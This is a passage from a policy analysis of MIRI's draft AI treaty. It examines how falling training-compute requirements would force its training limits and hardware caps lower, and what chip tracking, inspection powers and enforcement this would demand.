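operations. With 16 chips and u = 1, this gives the draft's figures of about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years, or 730 days, for 10^24. (Its assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed amounts to full use at 16 bits.)

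As the requirement falls, D shrinks in proportion, and only reducing N can keep it at 730 days. The cap after t years is therefore 16/g^t.

| Catch-up rate | Cap after one year (H100s) | Cap after two years (H100s) | Time until the cap is below one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 10× a year | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| 20× a year | 0.8 | 0.04 | 11 months |
| 60× a year | 0.3 | under 0.01 | 8 months |

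A cap below one H100 would require someone to account for every chip of that class. The draft agreement calls for far less. States need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and the drafters chose not to require formal registration of individual chips.

The timetable starts when the training requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP, which may not have happened yet. If the dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to reach it, and the cap can stay where it is until efficiency gains have removed most of that time. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, the training time drops from 2,000 years to two in three years, and to a week two years after that.

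Two years is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because when methods are improving this fast, a developer can finish sooner by waiting for better ones before starting. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a developer who waits w years finishes after w + 2/g^w years. At 3× a year, the best choice is to wait about nine months, and the model is ready after 20 months in all. At 10× a year, a developer who waits eight months and then trains for five has the model after 13 months. This assumes that the new methods reach the person hiding the chips, which is likely if researchers keep publishing them and less likely otherwise.

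The draft already leaves one gap. It bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement, but anyone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that threshold in 73 days, provided the model fits in the chips' memory. For this to take two years as well, the cap on unmonitored clusters would have to start at 1.6 H100s.

Other proposals combine run limits and hardware caps differently. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters faster than 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* for those faster than 10^18, or about 1,000. Both ban training at 10^27 FLOP, which the largest unlicensed cluster would take about 320 years to reach under the first proposal and 32 under the second. These times are long only because the run limit is high, since both hardware caps are much looser than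 MIRI's. If training efficiency grows 10× a year, the time needed to match a present-day 10^27 FLOP run under the second proposal would fall from 32 years to two in just over 14 months.

### With realistic chip use

Real training runs never reach a chip's peak speed, because the processors spend part of the time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues call their assumption of 50% "realistic but optimistic". Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumes 40% of peak 8-bit speed to estimate the cost of runs of those sizes. On that assumption, 16 H100s would need two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP, or five years if the developer used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed.

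Utilisation also varies by training stage. *Thomson* (2026), the developers' paper on the model of that name, reports 35% for one stage of reinforcement learning and 85% for continued pre-training. The higher figure looks implausible as a share of the chips' peak speed and may instead be the share of time the chips were busy.

None of this changes the timetable much. Assuming five years instead of two makes a difference of a factor of 2.5, which falling compute requirements offset in ten months if they fall by a factor of 3 a year, and in under five months if they fall by a factor of 10. Inefficient use of chips delays the cuts to the limits, but doesn't slow them once they begin.

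### How MIRI chose its numbers

The MIRI Technical Governance Team set out to let the world keep the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Setting the limit too low would waste a great deal of value, while setting it too high might be fatal. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

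The team set the limit below the frontier of the day. They believed that the best models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated researcher for March 2028. The limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars to reach. It is a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which the team describe as near-frontier models.

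That margin has to cover the delay before a treaty takes effect, which the team imagine as one to two years. If training efficiency grows 3× a year, a margin of four or five times is gone in 15 to 18 months. At 10× a year, it is gone in seven or eight months, and efficiency grows a hundredfold in two years. Drafters who expected that rate and a two-year delay would have to write 10^22 FLOP into the text for the limit to be as strict on the first day as 10^24 was when they wrote it. The team kept 10^24 even though they expected models trained with that much compute to be more capable by then, "maybe much more capable", and knew of evidence for a rate well above 3×. Their safety margin is mostly the unknown distance between the 2025 frontier and the dangerous level, and the factor of four or five adds little to it.

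There are other reasons for the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. Above it, inspectors can control training methods as well as the amount of compute. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so a method invented after the treaty begins should never appear in a monitored run.

This leaves the team with two bets, which it openly calls gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with whatever people discover illicitly afterwards. If inspection works, a fall in the compute required mainly threatens the second bet. The last column of the first table is then the more useful one, though nobody knows whether the requirement will be anywhere near 10^24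 FLOP when the treaty starts.

The team put safety first and gave little weight to ease of detection. Higher limits would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. The team concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A drafter who gave more weight to enforcement would choose higher limits and accept more risk that they are too high.

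### Sudden gains

The formula assumes that progress is even over the year, but real progress is uneven, which is why Scher and colleagues worry about jumps. If the requirement fell by exactly 3× a year, everyone would see the agreement becoming unstable well in advance, but a single large discovery might give little warning.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the transformer made training 7.2 times more efficient, based on a comparison of 103 transformer models with 127 others, mostly of older designs. After another gain of that size, MIRI's cluster cap would have to fall from 16 chips to about two in one step. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 3.3× to 45.7×, equivalent to between about one and three and a half years of progress if efficiency triples each year.

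Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77× for the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, which is four years of progress at that rate. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. They also cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run.

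Such jumps should not be added to the annual rates, because the 3× figure is an average over 2012 to 2023 and already includes the transformer. A jump does change the margin that a limit needs between reviews. At 3× a year, a committee that meets annually has to keep the limit 3 × 7.2, or about 22, times below the requirement if the limit is to withstand one discovery as large as the transformer. At 10× a year, the factor is 72. With the 77× estimate, it is 231 even at 3× a year. The draft lets officials change the numbers in an emergency, but this helps only if they hear of the discovery before somebody uses it.

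It is doubtful that inspectors would learn of such a method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in small experiments. Inspectors could therefore read about an advance as important as the transformer and see nothing alarming. The same property also makes such methods harder to discover when large training runs are banned, so a treaty that works should make the largest jumps in efficiency rarer. Nobody knows how much rarer, because people have found such methods only while compute was growing.

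### How low could the requirement go?

All these timetables depend on the requirement continuing to fall. It must stop falling at some point, because training a capable model always takes some computation, and the limit could then stop falling too.

The 2023 model from Epoch AI includes a ceiling of this kind, with efficiency growing at a steady rate and then levelling off as it approaches the ceiling. Its published settings, again based on a staff poll, imply a median of just over five orders of magnitude of further improvement on the methods of 2023, with an 80% interval from about two to about twelve. If the dangerous capability would have taken 10^27 FLOP in 2023, the requirement would stop falling at a little under 10^22 in the median case, close to MIRI's reporting threshold. The interval puts that floor anywhere from roughly 10^25, where a limit of 10^24 would never have to fall, down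 to 10^15, an amount of computation an H100 at full speed could do in about one second.

The human brain is a more concrete comparison. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match what the brain does. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to around 10^24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra used this figure as one of several reference points in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI. The estimate is very uncertain. Several of the methods Carlsmith reviewed give between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, which would put the lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's limit and its reporting threshold are both in that range.

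The figure suggests that some procedure can turn roughly 10^24 operations of experience into an adult human mind. Evolution used vastly more computation to find that procedure, but a treaty limit counts only the final training run, so the computation used in the search doesn't help inspectors. People often treat the figure as a lower bound, but the brain may not learn as efficiently as possible, and a machine could train on much better material than a child gets. On the other hand, engineers may not find a method as good as the brain's, and one human lifetime's worth of learning may not be enough for the abilities the treaty's drafters fear. The comparison makes it hard to claim that dangerous AI must always take 10^27 FLOP to train, but it gives little evidence about whether the limits would have to fall to 10^24, 10^22 or lower.

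A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day. The comment gives no evidence for this number, which is a hundredth of the low end of the brain range. If the requirement started at 10^24 FLOP and fell steadily, it would reach 10^20 in just over eight years at 3× a year, or four years at 10×. But the decline might slow at smaller scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress they count between 2012 and 2023 may come to only about 20×, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. Runs of 10^20 FLOP are ten thousand times larger, so this is weak evidence at best.

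The commenter argued that enforcing a ban on training runs of 10^20 FLOP would be hopelessly impractical, so the plan should never require such a ban. That argument holds whether or not one accepts the number.

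## How many more developers, chips and sites would have to be policed?

A lower limit covers developers who previously couldn't have afforded to train a model capable enough to ban. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how this happens. In it, what a developer gets for a dollar depends on algorithmic efficiency and on hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. When either improves, a given capability costs less to train, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A developer who spends the same amount as before also gets a more capable model (the "performance effect").

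One example has three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little money. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can do so after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual or academic group after a third. By then the large investor is far beyond X. The example has no dollar figures.

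The largest AI budgets have grown fastest. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders. The leaders also publish less about their methods than they used to, which slows the access effect for everyone else.

A treaty would change the model's result by putting a ceiling on the performance of developers who obey it. Pilz and colleagues discuss tasks that already have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leaders reach the ceiling on such a task, smaller developers catch up with them. A treaty limit that falls in step with the compute requirement would have the same effect. The access effect would continue after the performance effect had stopped, so lawful developers would lose the lead that might have helped them defend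 against the others.

### What a run costs

MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at about $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000 and 10^26 about $100 million. Scher and colleagues base their own cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, running at half its 8-bit speed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a rough check on this price. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $36 million at this price, and Anthropic's chief executive said that it cost "a few $10M's to train". For 10^23 FLOP, Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) gives a higher figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, in a description of a dataset that dates from 2024. All of these prices leave out staff, experiments and failed attempts.

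Better hardware makes a fixed number of operations cheaper, but slowly. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 1.3× a year, because the best chips get faster but also somewhat more expensive. At that rate, the price of 10^24 FLOP takes almost nine years to fall tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency achieves the same reduction in 25 months, even at the low catch-up rate of 3× a year.

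Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by about 4× a year at the low catch-up rate and 13× a year at the middle catch-up rate of 10× a year. Two older examples from Pilz and colleagues are close to the low figure. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8× a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a fall of 3.2× a year.

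The rental price would give inspectors too low an estimate of what a forbidden run costs, though. The draft agreement puts all large clusters in monitored facilities, so somebody planning such a run would have to buy chips rather than rent them. Performing 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 130 H100s, on the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip use. Epoch AI put the 2023 price of an H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000. At that price, the cluster would cost between $3.1 million and $6.2 million, several times the rental price. Hardware might also stop getting cheaper for this buyer, since the agreement would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. But if training efficiency grows 3× a year, it would take one to two years to cancel the extra cost of buying.

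### How many models have crossed each threshold

Public databases mostly count models. The 2023 figures below come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), except the last, which follows from Epoch AI's finding that the first known model above 10^26 FLOP came out in 2025. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI and from Scher and colleagues. The costs are scaled from the million-dollar estimate.

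| Training compute above | Models by end of 2023 | Models by about mid-2025 | Rental cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 54 | at least 324 | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 19 | 50 to 100 | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 33, and perhaps 22 more | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 2 | $100 million |

The top row exaggerates the growth because Kumar and Manning count only "notable" models (those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important), while the 324 includes every model Epoch AI believed to be above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI considered only 156 of the 324 notable. Its records of these large models grew from 11 in 2020 to 81 in 2024. *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student's coursework, lists about 491 in an undated copy of Epoch's file, which is weak evidence for a current total.

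Individual entries are also uncertain. Epoch AI says its "confident" compute estimates are accurate within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Of the two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 is well above the threshold at 4.6 × 10^26, but Claude Opus 4 may have taken as little as 5 × 10^25. Several OpenAI and Google models on the list of 33 have no numerical estimate, so some may belong in the bottom row.

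How many existing developers a treaty would have stopped therefore depends heavily on the limit it sets. By mid-2025, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out 50 to 100 models, and one of 10^25 would have ruled out 33. A limit of 10^27, the level in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would have ruled out no known models. But both proposals regulate training from 10^25 FLOP, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten they also ban clusters faster than 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. Those speeds correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

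Twelve developers made the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Ten of the twelve developers are American or Chinese, and the other two are the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. At this threshold, the American and Chinese governments could deal directly with nearly all the developers.

For inspectors, however, these counts are too low, because inspectors have to approve training runs. Epoch AI counts a model once, however many versions its developer makes from it. The draft's definition of a training run also covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings, whether or not the developer releases anything. The public data do not include a count of the runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP that would need approval. Ordinary research could easily produce many more such runs than there are released models.

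### Have the forecasts held up?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models will exceed certain training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They expect the computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1× a year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 45 to 148.

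Epoch AI instead starts with the cost of the largest training run and estimates the sizes of smaller runs from how they have historically been distributed below the largest. It forecasts about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47 for the end of 2027. By 2030 it forecasts 235, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

These predictions can be checked against only a short record. For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning predicted 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP and 3 to 11 above 10^26. Epoch AI's list, whose latest entries are from mid-2025, has 33 models above the first threshold and 2 above the second. The first count was on track to match the prediction, especially if some of the 22 borderline models belong on the list. The second is too incomplete to judge. Kumar and Manning also report that their intervals contain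 every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they used data from those years to build the model.

The forecast for 2026 is harder to check because developers no longer publish enough to estimate the compute used in the largest training runs. In a summary that includes data from July 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training compute is growing about 5× a year, so developers have probably trained larger models since then.

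Both forecasts assume there is no treaty. Their counts rise because developers spend more each year while the threshold stays fixed, and a ban on large runs would stop that growth. A treaty's limit instead moves down towards smaller developers, so the number of developers it newly covers depends on how much more common cheap runs are than expensive ones.

### How quickly the numbers could grow

Suppose the number of developers able to afford a training run is proportional to its cost raised to the power −a. If the cost falls by a factor of s, the number of developers grows by a factor of s^a. A hundredfold fall in cost would then multiply the number of potential developers by 10 if a is 0.5, and by 100 if a is 1.

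The model counts give a rough estimate of the exponent a for models that developers have actually built. In mid-2025 there were at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and at least 33 above 10^25. Raising the threshold a hundredfold therefore cuts the number of models about tenfold, which makes a almost exactly 0.5. The 2023 counts of 54 and 4 give 0.57. If all 22 borderline models are above 10^25, the 2025 estimate drops to 0.39.

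These estimates are probably low, because databases omit small models more often than large ones. For a to be 1 over this range, there would need to be about 3,300 models above 10^23 FLOP, ten times as many as Epoch AI had found. Kumar and Manning's fit to notable models implies a much lower value. In their fit, each size class receives about ten times as much total compute as the class a tenth its size, so each class contains about the same number of models and a is close to zero well below the frontier. They warn that their database leaves out many small models, and test corrections that amount to values of a between 0.1 and 0.5.

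A single exponent is also too simple near the frontier. The drop from 33 models above 10^25 FLOP to two above 10^26 corresponds to an a of about 1.2, although this estimate rests on very few models. A limit that started at 10^26 might therefore cover new developers quickly when it was first lowered, and more slowly afterwards. MIRI's limit of 10^24 starts below this steep range.

The table shows how much the number of developers able to afford a run would grow in two years, from algorithmic efficiency alone.

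| Catch-up rate | Run becomes cheaper by | Growth in developers if a = 0.5 | Growth in developers if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 9× | 3× | 9× |
| 10× a year | 100× | 10× | 100× |
| 60× a year | 3,600× | 60× | 3,600× |

Suppose the dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and only the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list can afford it. After two years of training efficiency improving 10× a year, 120 developers could afford it if a is 0.5, or 1,200 if a is 1. Hardware that improves 1.3× a year would raise these numbers by 30% and 70%, respectively.

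The estimate of 0.5 is based on developers who have trained such models, though, while the table covers everyone who could. Far more companies can spend $100,000 on a training run than have a reason to. The gap is probably smaller for runs costing $100 million, since few companies can afford them and most of those already train models. If so, a is higher for ability than for models built, perhaps close to 1, but we can't tell from the model counts how much higher.

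### Where the chips are

Inspectors would mostly look for chips, and a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many developers rent from these companies. If inspectors can see what runs in Amazon's data centres, they can see what Amazon's customers run there too. A thousand new developers renting there would add no new sites to inspect, though they may add many training runs to approve.

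The number of large sites looks manageable. Epoch AI tracks more than 500 large clusters, and Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The largest AI sites hold very large numbers of chips. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, for example, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

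The draft's cluster cap of 16 H100-equivalents would apply to far smaller installations than these. Its examples include three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, and a single GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 newer Nvidia chips. Scher and colleagues say that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, but companies and universities may. Epoch AI's list covers only large clusters, so it doesn't show how many sites the cap would cover.

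The number of sites would not necessarily grow smoothly as the cap fell. A server commonly holds eight H100s. A cap of 16 H100s exempts anyone with one or two of these servers, whereas a cap just below eight would cover everyone who has one. If the cap has to shrink with the compute requirement, it drops from 16 to eight in under eight months when the requirement falls 3× a year, and in under four months when it falls 10×. The largest increase in sites might therefore come with the first or second cut, when the cap drops below the size of a server that many organisations have bought.

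### Chips that nobody is tracking

The growing share of chips held by large companies doesn't necessarily make a treaty easier to enforce. Barnett points out that a treaty can fail even if most chips are easy to find, because its success depends on the absolute number of untracked ones. The share outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% in under two years. But if the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.25× a year over that period, a rate Kumar and Manning take from an earlier forecast, the amount outside those five companies would have more than tripled. Much of it sits in other large data centres that inspectors could find, so this is only an upper limit on how fast the hard-to-find part grew.

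Barnett lists several ways chips could end up untracked. Smugglers leave no formal records, so sales and banking data won't show what they have moved. Governments that expect a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand, and some may already have them in military data centres that they don't want foreigners to inspect. States that refuse to join could buy large quantities. He gives no figures for any of these. The agreement's drafters expect few loose chips to be missing once inspectors have catalogued the clusters, but they give no count either.

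An estimate of the total number of smuggled chips would be of limited help, because so few are enough for a large training run. The 130 H100s that could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days have less than 1/5,000 of the computing power at New Carlisle. If chips with 1% of that site's computing power went missing and ended up in a single cluster, they could do the same run in less than two days. Smugglers would have to be very unsuccessful to obtain fewer than a few hundred chips in total. It is probably harder for them to bring enough chips together in one place, with power and fast connections, without anyone noticing.

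Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run would take about 130,000 H100s, a thousand times as many as for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Small-scale smuggling could not supply that many chips, so it is mainly a problem for treaties whose limits are low or have already fallen a long way.

### Able to train, or likely to try?

Training a capable model takes expertise as well as money and chips. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem that requires skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposed agreement would ban. But copying a published method takes less skill than inventing one, so the number of people who could repeat last year's work is presumably larger and growing.

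Far fewer people would attempt an illegal training run than could afford one. They would need a reason to break the law for a model they couldn't openly sell, and established companies have a great deal to lose. Scher and colleagues single out two threats: countries outside the agreement and secret projects backed by governments inside it. The access effect changes little for most governments, since almost any state could find $5 million for chips and quite a few could find $5 billion. Cheaper training helps a government mainly by making the project smaller and therefore easier to hide. Private groups, by contrast, become able to pay for a run they previously couldn't.

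Inspectors don't know in advance who will try to train a forbidden model, so they have to monitor everyone able to do it, and the work grows with the size of that group. If one in a hundred made an attempt, inspectors could expect about one attempt from 120 able developers and about twelve from 1,200. More attempts would mean more investigations and a greater chance that at least one attempt goes undetected.

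Treaty drafters who think that a single dangerous model could be fatal have to plan for everyone able to train one. This means everyone who has, or could get, enough chips outside monitored sites, since inspectors at a few data centres can deal with those who rent. A law meant only to track what the leading companies are doing can be planned around the much smaller number of developers who actually train large models, because missing a few of them does little harm.

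## What powers would enforcement need as the limits fall?

To watch everyone able to train a forbidden model, inspectors must first find the chips. Scher and colleagues rate eleven tools for finding them, from satellites to sting operations, at each of six cluster sizes. They give separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for foreign governments checking that it searched honestly. The table lists the tools they rate "very useful" in the domestic search.

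| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | Most useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews, inspections, satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews, inspections, satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews, inspections |
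| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, interviews, inspections, compensation, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, compensation, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The ratings are the drafters' own judgements, and they report no trials of the methods.

### How the search changes with size

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and the press has often already written about it. Scher and colleagues call such sites hard to hide, and think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state could still disguise one, so they suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much power as a large data centre.

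For clusters below 10,000 chips, satellites become less reliable and investigators depend more on records and witnesses. The law would require every owner of a cluster above the cap to register it. Officials would compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. They would also interview people who build and maintain data centres, including technicians who install cooling. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it is to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become "quite difficult" below 100.

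At a limit of 100 chips, the drafters downgrade sales records to "somewhat useful", probably because small lots are easy to resell without paperwork. They think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 700 clusters of 130 chips, each able to perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The drafters therefore add undercover work, in which police would pose as buyers or sellers of chips, infiltrate smuggling networks and watch the repair trade.

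At 16 chips, even inspections are only somewhat useful. The chips alone draw about 11 kilowatts, and the two servers that hold them fit in an ordinary office, so inspectors have to know where to look. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters this small reliably, although somebody might notice a run lasting two years.

Some of the tools that still work at this size are mild. Owners who obey the law would fill in a form and perhaps move their servers to a monitored building, where they could still use them remotely. In return, the government might offer them cheap electricity or buy the chips. The police would use informants, undercover officers and searches to find owners who hide their chips. Lowering the cap places little burden on most owners, but the police have to look for the few evaders among many more people, and by more intrusive means. To that extent the argument's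 last step is right, and enforcement needs stronger powers as well as more inspectors.

### What states would have to accept

Articles IV and V of the draft agreement make the search for chips a legal duty. Under Article V, each state has 120 days to locate all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities, and give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. If a state keeps its chips at too many sites to monitor, the technical body can order it to use fewer sites.

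Under Article IV, before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP starts, the state has to show the technical body all the code and data and estimate the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques, and either country's inspectors can refuse permission. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Inspectors may not take any data away, to protect trade secrets and personal data.

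Enforcement would need powers that go far beyond existing law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the drafters' timetable, which allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. If the compute requirement has just reached 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins, and then falls by a factor of three each year, the cap would have to drop from 16 chips to about two by the end of those two years. Inspectors would finish their register of 16-chip clusters just as they needed one of two-chip clusters, which are close to the size at which the drafters list no useful tool.

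Domestic police also can't reassure a rival government, which may suspect their state of hiding its own project. Foreign inspectors have fewer tools than police, since stings across a border would violate sovereignty. They can spot-check sales records and rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, and a state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision.

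The Executive Council is the agreement's governing body, and at first only the United States and China belong to it. It approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, and raising that number takes consensus too. Twenty may be enough when inspectors are looking for buildings with 10,000 chips, but if the chip limit has fallen to a few chips, the same 20 inspections would have to cover any office or workshop that might hold a server. The two countries would then have to rely mainly on their own intelligence services, which the draft encourages them to use.

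### Which monitoring tools are ready?

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now and show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover chips that people keep on their own premises. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Power monitoring can reveal a large cluster, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.

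These tools suit large sites and rented chips. But lowering the cap mostly brings in small, privately owned clusters, for which meters built into the chips would be more useful. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and four more years to deploy them widely. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years.

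Scher and colleagues use the same earlier study but are more hopeful. They expect development to take two to five years and think governments could then refit existing chips in one or two years. This assumes governments already know where the chips are, but finding them is the problem at 16 chips and below. Built-in meters could make it cheaper to monitor chips that inspectors have found, but wouldn't help much in finding old ones.

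### Lower caps and memory limits

Barnett suggests that if the original cap proved too loose, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters before lowering the cap, because lower caps would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The cap might also need to be lowered if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites that are each within the rules.

A cluster can train a model efficiently only if its memory holds the model's parameters and several other numbers for each parameter. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. The parameters of the largest published models alone take up about a terabyte, so training such a model on 16 chips would be difficult even without a new rule. A memory limit would also exclude somewhat smaller models.

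But a memory limit probably has to fall too, because some gains in training efficiency also let smaller models perform better. For example, Alibaba's model with 30 billion parameters outscored an older one with 72 billion. At best, a memory limit would delay the point at which the cap has to drop below one server.

Barnett's other two suggestions would extend enforcement from people who own AI chips to anyone whose traffic or conduct looks suspicious. Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that might come from scattered chips working together, although competent developers might disguise the patterns. Intelligence agencies could also search for these distributed projects directly.

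He also recommends steps that would make a low cap less painful later. Governments could discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead. They could also require new chips to report their location continuously and to stop working if they can't. Police would not have to search for servers that stay in large data centres. But these measures do nothing about chips already sold, and they would have to start years before the cap fell.

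### Who can lower the limits?

Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, proposes changes to the limits and has emergency power to change them for thirty days. That power covers the cluster cap as well as the training limits. A change lasts longer only if approved by the Executive Council, where every member has a veto. The article includes no rule on whether the Director-General may renew a change that has expired.

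Thirty days is little time to persuade two rival governments, but the compute requirement doesn't fall much in that time. It falls by about 9% if training efficiency grows 3× a year, 17% at 10× and 29% at 60×. A veto matters far more, because the old limit then returns while the requirement keeps falling.

Suppose the dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of the veto, twice the training limit. The limit then goes back to 10^24 and stays there.

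| Catch-up rate | Time until the limit equals the requirement | Permitted compute as a multiple of the requirement after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 5 | 50 |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 30 | 1,800 |

At the middle rate, within a year of the veto a developer who obeyed the limit could use five times as much compute as the dangerous model would then need. Ordinary revision would be too slow, because the draft's review conferences meet every three years, and in that time the compute needed falls 27-fold even at the low rate.

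A government might veto a lower limit because it would make its companies' currently permitted models illegal, or because it suspects its rival of exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage. The rival might also be unwilling to share its evidence because doing so would expose a spy.

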